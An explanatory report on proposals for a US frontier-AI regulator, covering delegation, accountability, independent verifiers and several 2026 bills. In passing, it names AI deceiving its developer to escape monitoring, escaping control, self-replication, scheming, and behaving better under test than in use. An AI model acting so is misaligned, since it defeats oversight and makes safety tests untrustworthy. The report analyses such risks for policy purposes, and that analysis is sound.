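# Proposals for an expert AI regulator and its democratic accountability

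## What would an expert AI regulator be, and to whom would it answer?

An expert AI regulator would be a public agency with power over the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bills usually define these models by how much computation was used to train them. A legislature creates an expert agency by statute, and the agency hires for technical knowledge and makes and enforces rules in one field, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Since 2023, legislators, AI companies and researchers have proposed such an agency for AI, with powers to test, license or halt frontier models.

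The case for an expert AI regulator starts from what legislatures lack, including knowledge. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organizations wrote to the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do, or into whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories want regulation, so they have reason to stress the point, but it is hard to dispute because the companies hold most of the relevant evidence.

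Time is also short. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in the same month that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Even a bill that passes may take effect slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one whose main measures would mostly begin 18 months after enactment. A technical threshold written into such a law could be obsolete before it took effect. The people who could write a good threshold and revise it quickly are unelected. They work in AI companies, research groups and a few government offices, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department.

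### From a vote to an order

These experts would get their power from voters through an elected Congress. Suppose Congress passes a statute that forbids developers to release any frontier model that poses "an unreasonable risk of mass casualties", and the statute creates an agency to work out what that phrase requires. Lawyers use the term delegation for a legislature's grant to an agency of power to make binding rules or decisions.

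The agency's biologists and computer scientists now have to turn the phrase into a test that a company can run. They settle on a trial in which the developer recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and asks them to carry out a harmless stand-in for the steps of making a dangerous virus. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. If the people with the model succeed more than twice as often as the others, the developer is not allowed to release the model.

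The agency makes that binding through rulemaking. It publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, answers them and issues the final version. A company might object that 50 people on each side are far too few to tell a ratio of 1.8 from one of 2.2. A biosecurity group might ask for a limit of 1.5. The agency has to respond to both comments, whether or not it changes the draft.

The finished rule is a form of licensing, which requires government permission before an activity such as training or releasing a model. Some licences may require only a form and a fee. The invented rule is a stricter type, approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until it has run required tests and a regulator has accepted the results. If a company's model scores 1.6, the agency might examine the trial directly or rely on an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that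 the government licenses to assess whether a developer's safety practices are adequate, before granting the licence.

Four months later, outside researchers find a way of prompting the model that raises the ratio to 3. The agency issues an emergency order, which temporarily suspends or restricts a model already in development or use. A company with millions of customers must switch off its model because one official applied a number that other officials chose.

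That number appears nowhere in the statute. Bressman (2003), in *Beyond Accountability*, describes an older theory of American government, the "transmission belt" model, that left no such gaps for agencies to fill. In this model, an agency merely carries out clear instructions from the legislature, so the legislature's authority covers everything the agency does. The model stopped fitting the facts after about 1930, when Congress began to pass regulatory statutes that granted broad powers with little guidance. In the invented case, Congress supplied only a phrase, and somebody on the agency's staff had to choose the ratio. Congress could write the ratio into the statute, but it would then have to legislate again whenever the test went out of date.

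### How large, how much, and who decides

People arguing over a figure like the ratio of two often fail to separate three questions: how large the risk is, how much risk is acceptable, and who should decide.

A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. The trial provides only part of that estimate. Experts would still have to estimate how many people might try to make a virus, how many of those who completed the steps could cause an outbreak, and how many people would die. These estimates may all be poor, but they are claims about the world that better evidence can correct.

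Setting a risk tolerance means deciding how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Two virologists could agree on every figure in a risk assessment and still disagree about whether faster drug discovery is worth a small added chance of an epidemic. No experiment would settle their disagreement, and their training gives them no special authority over the trade-off.

Someone could regard risk tolerance as entirely a value judgment and still want an agency to set it, provided that elected officials could reverse the decision. Showing that a decision rests on values therefore doesn't show that the legislature must make it, and the choice of decision-maker needs a separate argument.

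These matters easily merge in real proposals. ARI and its co-signatories ask that the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards, but they leave open whether Congress, an agency or the president should set them, and how strict they should be. Under one current bill, as summarized by Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would therefore both assess how dangerous a model is and decide how much danger to tolerate.

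### Four checks on an agency

Critics of delegation often call it undemocratic. Kahan (1999) regards the charge as empty, because "democracy" has several rival meanings, each built around a different good, and the delegation schemes familiar in American law always serve some of those goods. Kahan may go too far, since an agency that no elected person could influence would fail on most of the meanings. But the argument is a good reason to ask for something more definite than "democratic". Democratic accountability becomes easier to judge when it consists of four things that anyone can look up in a bill or in the surrounding law:

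1. Who appoints the agency's heads, and who can remove them?
2. Who can overrule a decision once the agency has made it?
3. To whom must the agency give reasons?
4. Who can sue?

An agency can answer to quite different people in different ways. In the invented case, the president might appoint the agency's head with the Senate's consent, while only a new Act of Congress could change the ratio. The agency might have to give its reasons to everyone who commented on the draft. A company that failed the trial could very probably sue, but a citizen who feared a model that had passed might be unable to sue unless the statute allowed it. If citizens could not sue, the agency would face legal pressure mostly from the side that wants looser rules.

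Appointment, removal and overruling are forms of political accountability. Ferejohn (2006), in *Accountability and Contracting Out by Global Administrative Bodies*, contrasts this with legal accountability, which rests on reasons that connect an official's conduct to the law. In Ferejohn's view, political accountability works best when the people entitled to hold the official to account exercise it, while legal accountability needs a third party with no personal interest in the case, such as a judge.

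Bressman argues that legal checks on an agency, like political ones, contribute to its democratic legitimacy. Under the popular "presidential control" model, American agencies are legitimate because they answer to the one official the whole nation elects. Bressman replies that a majority, or a president acting for one, can be arbitrary, and that guarding against arbitrary power is one of the main purposes of the constitutional structure. If the agency licensed one company's model at a ratio of 2.3 and refused a rival's at 2.1, few voters would notice, and a president friendly to the favoured company might be pleased. The duty to explain departures from past practice, which American courts came to impose on agencies in the decades after the Second World War, is aimed at this kind of conduct.

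From 1984 to 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But where Congress has given an agency discretion, they ask whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). A court could therefore rule on whether "release" covers a model that a company uses only internally, but it should not pick a ratio of its own. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance.

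Stephenson and Gersen (2023) argue in *Over Accountability* that an effective mechanism for holding officials to account can make them less likely to act in the interest of the people they serve. An AI regulator who expected to be fired after any accident, but never for keeping a useful model off the market, would have reason to refuse licences that the public would want granted.

### The case for expert agencies and the worry about them

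The classic defence of expert agencies is *The Administrative Process* (1938), by James Landis, a principal architect of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and by then dean of Harvard Law School. Landis thought that modern industries needed continuous supervision by people who knew them well, which neither courts nor legislatures could provide. He called the agency "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes". An agency could write rules, investigate and judge cases, and each task would inform the others. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) recounts that Landis also wanted agencies kept at a distance from politics, and complained that professional standards had sometimes suffered under political superiors. Independent agencies were designed to provide that distance, and until June 2026 the president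 could remove their heads only for a cause named in statute. But Landis thought the legislature should make choices that had engaged the loyalties of whole classes of people, because the losers would not accept them as matters of expert judgment.

After the war, Landis chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines. The airlines campaigned against a second term for him, and President Truman declined to renominate him. The episode suggests that independence from the president, once in office, gives a regulator little protection against an industry that can influence who is appointed, though it does not refute the case for expertise. By 1960, when Landis wrote a report on the agencies for President-elect Kennedy, he had come to support stronger presidential leadership. *Reforming the Regulatory Process* (Ritchie, 2012) traces this change in his view of regulatory commissions.

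The political scientist Theodore Lowi made that kind of influence the centre of *The End of Liberalism* (1969, reissued in 2009). Lowi argued that American government grew by taking on the programmes that organized interests demanded and assigning them to agencies, which those same interests then captured. This is now usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Lowi blamed vague statutes. When Congress gives an agency no clear standard, he argued, officials settle the matter by bargaining with the groups they deal with every day, and the result is "the atrophy of institutions of popular control". James Q. Wilson quotes this phrase in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990) when discussing Lowi's remedy, "juridical democracy", under which the Supreme Court would strike down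 any delegation that lacked clear standards of implementation. In *Law vs. Public Policy* (2003), Lowi still objected to statutes that are mere "instructions to administrators", and held with John Locke that a legislature should govern by standing laws known to the people.

Schoenbrod (1987) sought to answer the two main objections to Lowi's remedy. Richard Pierce doubted that courts could devise and apply a workable test for improper delegation. Richard Stewart agreed that no manageable test existed, and added that detailed statutory commands would make government less responsible. For AI, the point about detailed commands seems more serious, since a bad ratio fixed in a statute would stay there until Congress found time to replace it. However, Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker, in work discussed on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, warn that an agency may use a broad, vaguely worded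 grant of power many years later for purposes that the Congress which passed it never considered. A phrase such as "an unreasonable risk of mass casualties" could come to cover many such purposes.

Landis and Lowi disagree less about the invented rule than their reputations suggest. Both would want Congress to settle a choice that deeply divides the public. Landis would leave other choices to professionals, while Lowi would let no one make them without a clear standard. Both views are hard to apply because a ratio of two can be seen as either a technical detail or a decision about how many lives to put at risk.

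Three serious bills to create a federal regulator for frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026, and the executive branch was already vetting models without a statute. The proposals come at a bad time for agencies in general. Thomas (2026), in *Legitimacy and the Problem of the Administrative State*, describes two decades of attacks on agencies' legitimacy on a scale not seen since the 1930s, when Landis was writing.

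## What kinds of AI regulator have been proposed?

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal regulator that would keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until it had accepted evidence from trials that they were safe and effective. Self-driving cars were among the main examples. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by their design, complexity and capacity for harm. Makers of algorithms in lower-risk classes might only have to disclose how their products worked, or restrict how customers used them.

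In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new AI agency to a Senate subcommittee. The agency would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts. That September, the senators who led the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published the outline of a law. It called for an independent oversight body to license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of high-risk applications such as facial recognition.

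*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave three reasons why frontier models might need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer can't easily stop a released model from causing harm, and copies of a model can spread quickly. The paper, whose authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, recommended safety standards, registration so that governments know who is building what, and enforcement powers that might extend to licensing.

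California came close to creating a regulator in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division to supervise developers. The final version replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's regulations on auditing and on which models the law covered, but would not have licensed models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, it is widely believed that he vetoed it to protect OpenAI.

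Members of Congress continued to propose federal review of AI models before release. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators introduced S.5616 to set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have checked frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has very large computers and scientists with security clearances.

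The 2025 bill also postponed the design of a permanent regulator until there was some evidence to base it on. Its text, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, calls for a plan that would recommend standards, certification and licensing based on the test results, including any signs of self-replication or scheming. This order is sensible if there is time for it. The 2026 bills mostly would set up the regulator first and have it gather the evidence afterwards.

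By then licensing had lost much of its support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licences with a later one in which the federal government opposed even state regulation of frontier AI. Attitudes changed again in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, whose ability to attack computer systems alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns.

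### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Much of it concerned other matters, such as workforce training and advance notice of layoffs caused by AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts and shows that the draft's frontier provisions closely followed laws in California and New York and a bill then awaiting signature in Illinois. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework setting out their own risk thresholds and what they do to stay within them. They would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger, and retain a licensed IVO every six months.

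The draft Great American AI Act would have made CAISI a statutory body with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years, it would also have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that the bar on state enforcement made it worse than no law.

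On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much revised version of the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists two more sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further progress.

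The bill moves the supervisory work from CAISI's director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, so the Senate would not vote on the person who writes the rules and licenses the IVOs.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's obligations depend on which of three tiers it falls into. A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, over the previous 36 months and together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large frontier developer", the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

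Each tier carries the duties of those below it. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys the model, and must tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the government, report every three months on risks from models they use internally, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their framework. Only very large developers need an IVO. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

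The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company could build an extremely capable model and stay in the lowest tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on development but had not yet sold anything would need no safety framework, auditor or IVO. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

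The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also arise in one of the ways the bill lists, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. If such a risk were present or impending, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order. Companies would not need government permission to release a model.

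### How an independent verification organization works

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would do work that most people probably imagine a regulator's own staff doing. In the invented rule about virus-making, the agency itself chose the ratio of two. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would write such a limit into its own safety framework, and an IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough.

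An organization first applies to the Under Secretary for a licence. Its application includes a plan that describes the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would get a developer to correct a deficiency, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, can advise on the decision.

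The developer then retains a licensed IVO, within a year of the date when the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The IVO can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

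In the virus example, the IVO would probably start with the raw results of the trial. It could pay a biosecurity laboratory to repeat the trial with more people, but would remain responsible for the laboratory's work. It might conclude that the original trial was too small, or that a limit of two was too lax given how easily users could get around the model's safeguards. Its remit also covers the company's governance and monitoring, and models the company uses only internally.

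The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Its lead assessor signs a statement that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflict of interest. A critical report would not by itself keep a model off the market, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to Lori Trahan's office in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill. The Secretary then decides whether to issue an emergency order.

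The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have lacked adequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer did not carry it out. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put every serious defect in writing. This works against the temptation to please the company that hired it, but only if somebody finds out that the safeguards were inadequate.

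A developer could not choose government testers or replace them with a more agreeable team. The testers could compare different companies' unreleased models directly, and they might see classified intelligence that a private firm would not. However, federal agencies have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, and a government team that fell behind would have no rival to replace it. Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, wants a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers so that one that falls behind can be replaced. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect, fixed rules will not work for a technology that changes faster than the law.

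However, the market for IVOs would be small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. If each laboratory hired one IVO, an IVO that offended its only client could lose a fifth of the available business. Competition among verifiers may improve their methods, but with so few buyers it could also reward leniency. The bill's drafters seem to have recognized this risk, since the bill would require Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

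Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The revision still relies on IVOs and gives the government power to block a dangerous model, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July bill would have barred new state requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, targeting the state laws on which the June draft was modelled. Hashim and colleagues call the change part of a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change may be why Obernolte is not formally on the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

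### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals followed in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill. IVOs would test advanced models, as under the FRONTIER Act, but a developer would also need the government's approval before releasing one.

The FRONTIER Act lets a company release a model if the Commerce Department has not decided by the planned release date, and the Secretary can stop the release only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The MONITOR Act instead makes the company wait for a decision. An overworked office would therefore let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act and hold back harmless ones under the MONITOR Act, so the size of the staff could matter as much as the wording of the statute.

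Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that every company should have to accept "truly independent monitors" who could evaluate and report risks. Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The administration's AI task force, the SI Force, has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, without a statute requiring it.

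The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19 and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on December 2. The evaluators would test models before a company released them and before it used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the virus example, federal officials would both choose the ratio and run the trial. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

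The internal testing matters because an AI company can run a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and during that time the model may be helping to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out research that produces better AI systems. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers are enough to ban fully automated AI research.

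The power to set the speed of the whole industry would be much larger than the power to fail a model in a test. A biologist can say whether a model helps people make a virus, but no comparable measurement gives the right speed for an industry. The sponsors describe their proposal more modestly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs speaks of "targeted emergency authority" against serious and immediate dangers, and calls the proposal a floor on which states can build. Maloy stresses clear rules and outside checks on the companies' work. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once, well before the main requirements.

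Other ideas circulated in the autumn but did not become major bills. Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for certifying new models and creating a new federal agency. Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

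### Proposals from the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. Bloomberg has reported a similar Treasury proposal. FINRA is a private, non-profit organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to it and pay the fees that fund it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel those that break the rules.

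FINRA does this under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Commission had a chance to review the decision. The main attraction of a private AI regulator is that it could hire quickly and pay well, but one closely modeled on FINRA would still need supervision by a public agency with enough expertise to tell good rules from bad ones.

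Under a self-regulator like FINRA, an AI company would have to submit to a single body instead of choosing among several IVOs. This would make it harder for one company to find a lenient assessor, but the companies could still agree on rules that suited all of them. In the virus example, a committee with a seat for each developer might set the limit of two.

OpenAI used to ask simply for a licensing agency. Its 2026 federal blueprint combines a checkpoint at CAISI for frontier releases with private assessors and liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the checkpoint would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that the blueprint states the liability rule as a single principle, and that much depends on turning it into a workable standard. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs,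 Chris Lehane, urged Congress to put meaningful action ahead of perfect policy and to act before it adjourned.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that laboratories could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and that the bill would override some state laws.

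Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. But the two bills' powers to halt a model are more alike than this suggests. Both use the same figures for deaths and damage and require the risk to be imminent, although the FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of weapon and harmful conduct. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have made its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on such grounds, so it too could have narrowed the executive branch's current powers. The bills differ more clearly on verifiers, because the FRONTIER Act would license them and revoke the licences of those that failed.

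*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes well beyond the October draft. It calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. Blocking training, unlike blocking release, would require the government to judge a model that does not yet exist. Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes that a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This resembles the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development, but a fixed wait would leave an agency much less to decide.

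### The live proposals compared

The table compares the three main bills with Anthropic's draft. Its entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts follow the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Where the regulator sits | Who heads it | Who tests | Power over a model | Who writes the safety standard | Do state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July bill, revised in November) | Commerce Department | July text: an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary | IVOs | Can halt a model; no approval needed | Companies, in their own frameworks; no binding federal safety standard | July: many frontier-safety rules overridden. November: stronger laws survive |
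| MONITOR Act (December) | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, as head of the department | IVOs | Approval required before release | Government, through its terms of approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | Commerce Secretary, as head of the department | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing before internal or external use; Secretary can block | Government | Stronger laws survive |
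| Anthropic's draft (October) | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, as head of the department | Registered private evaluators | Can block a model only for an imminent and very severe risk | The statute fixes the threshold for a block | Some overridden |

All four proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a Secretary whom the president can fire at will. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked in 2023 for an independent body. Using an existing department saves time, and CAISI's staff already work there. But the department also promotes American business, including AI exports, and its Secretary would have to decide whether to halt a product that the rest of the department was helping to sell.

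These bills will expire if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, and the sponsors can reintroduce their bills then. The bills would still need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need Republican support. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act currently has a single Republican backer.

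## Would approval on the model of drug regulation work for frontier AI?

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Drug companies already need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, and people have compared the two since Tutt's 2017 paper. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played the remark down, according to a critical essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026).

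### How the FDA approves a drug

Suppose a company hopes a molecule will prevent heart attacks. After testing it in the laboratory and on animals, the company asks the FDA for permission to give the drug to people. If the agency does not object within 30 days, trials can begin. The FDA therefore knows about the drug before any volunteer takes it, and can follow the trials as they happen.

In Phase I, researchers give the drug to usually 20 to 100 healthy people to look for toxic effects and find a safe dose. In Phase II, they try it on up to a few hundred patients. Phase III may involve several thousand patients, whom the researchers assign at random to the drug or a placebo. They then count an endpoint, an outcome that the company and the FDA's staff agreed on beforehand. If 90 of 1,500 patients on the placebo have heart attacks and only 60 of 1,500 on the drug do, the result is hard to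 attribute to luck, because a drug with no effect would produce a gap that large in about one trial in 80.

When survival would take too long to measure, a cancer trial may use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether tumours shrink.

The company submits the results in an application, along with details of how it makes the drug and the label it proposes. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the application, often for most of a year. They may also consult a committee of outside experts, but the agency can reject the committee's advice, as it did in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The agency weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular illness, so side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for pancreatic cancer. If the application fails, the company can't sell the drug, though it can run more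 trials and apply again.

After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects, can require further trials or new warnings, and can take a drug off the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds the agency much weaker at this stage, because the company already has its approval. Makers of drugs approved in 2008 promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

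Much of drug approval depends on the drug staying the same. A pill sold ten years from now contains the same molecule that the Phase III patients took, so the trial is still evidence about it. Reviewers also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have measured liver damage for decades.

### What the power to refuse does

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the agency's methods would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as required tests combined with a power to refuse. That power can apply at any stage of a product's development, not only to its sale. Many regulations have only one of these parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, made companies report certain test results but gave no official the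 power to refuse a release because of them.

The combination changes how a firm behaves. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would have collected for itself, so the firm runs more tests and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so a company with ten drugs in development has good reason not to mislead the agency about the first.

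The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reached a similar view after bringing together specialists in the FDA, pharmaceuticals and AI. Its main finding is that the FDA's control over entry to the market made companies produce evidence that hardly existed before. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. The FDA publishes much of this evidence, along with its own analysis, so doctors, insurers and rival researchers can use it.

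AI companies face no such barrier, and the fines they risk after the event are small enough to budget for. They test their models, often by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But the AI Now Institute objects that the companies choose their own methods and measures, and that red-teaming tests only for faults. A regulator that weighs risks against benefits also needs evidence of the benefits, which AI policymakers have mostly neglected.

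The history supports the institute's point about incentives, but the FDA did not create the science of drug testing alone. Carpenter and Ezell stress that its standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers outside the agency shaped its use of phased trials. A regulator's power to refuse AI models would give companies a strong reason to look for good tests, but it would not guarantee that they found any.

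### Where frontier models fit badly

A frontier model is hard to define as a product. Its developer may update it every few weeks, and a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs. Any of these changes can alter what the model can do, and it is unclear which should count as a new product that needs a new approval. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring it only for new models could let a dangerous change go unreviewed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act left it to the Under Secretary to define a "substantial modification".

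Thousands of patients taking the same drug provide a large sample for studying its effects, but thousands of companies using differently modified versions of an AI model may not, because a failure in one version might be weak evidence about the others. Many of those companies also lack the skills and the access to the developer's records that they would need to test their own versions properly.

A model can do damage before its developer applies to release it, because someone could steal it or the developer could use it internally, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or even before a company operates a big data centre. This would resemble the FDA's permission to start human trials, except that the regulator would have no animal tests to rely on.

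They regard the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the most important obstacle. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's idea of a danger that people can name but can't assign a probability to. Some AI dangers may be worse than that, because nobody has thought of them yet. Banking regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers can make the same kind of mistake. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn to behave better during tests than it does in use.

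The hypothetical virus-making trial described earlier has a severe form of this problem. A regulator could enrol enough people to get a clear measure of the share who complete the steps, but that share is a surrogate endpoint. Cancer researchers can check whether shrinking tumours predict longer survival by following patients until they die. Nobody can check in that way whether success at a harmless exercise predicts an epidemic, because the regulation is meant to prevent the epidemic they would need to observe.

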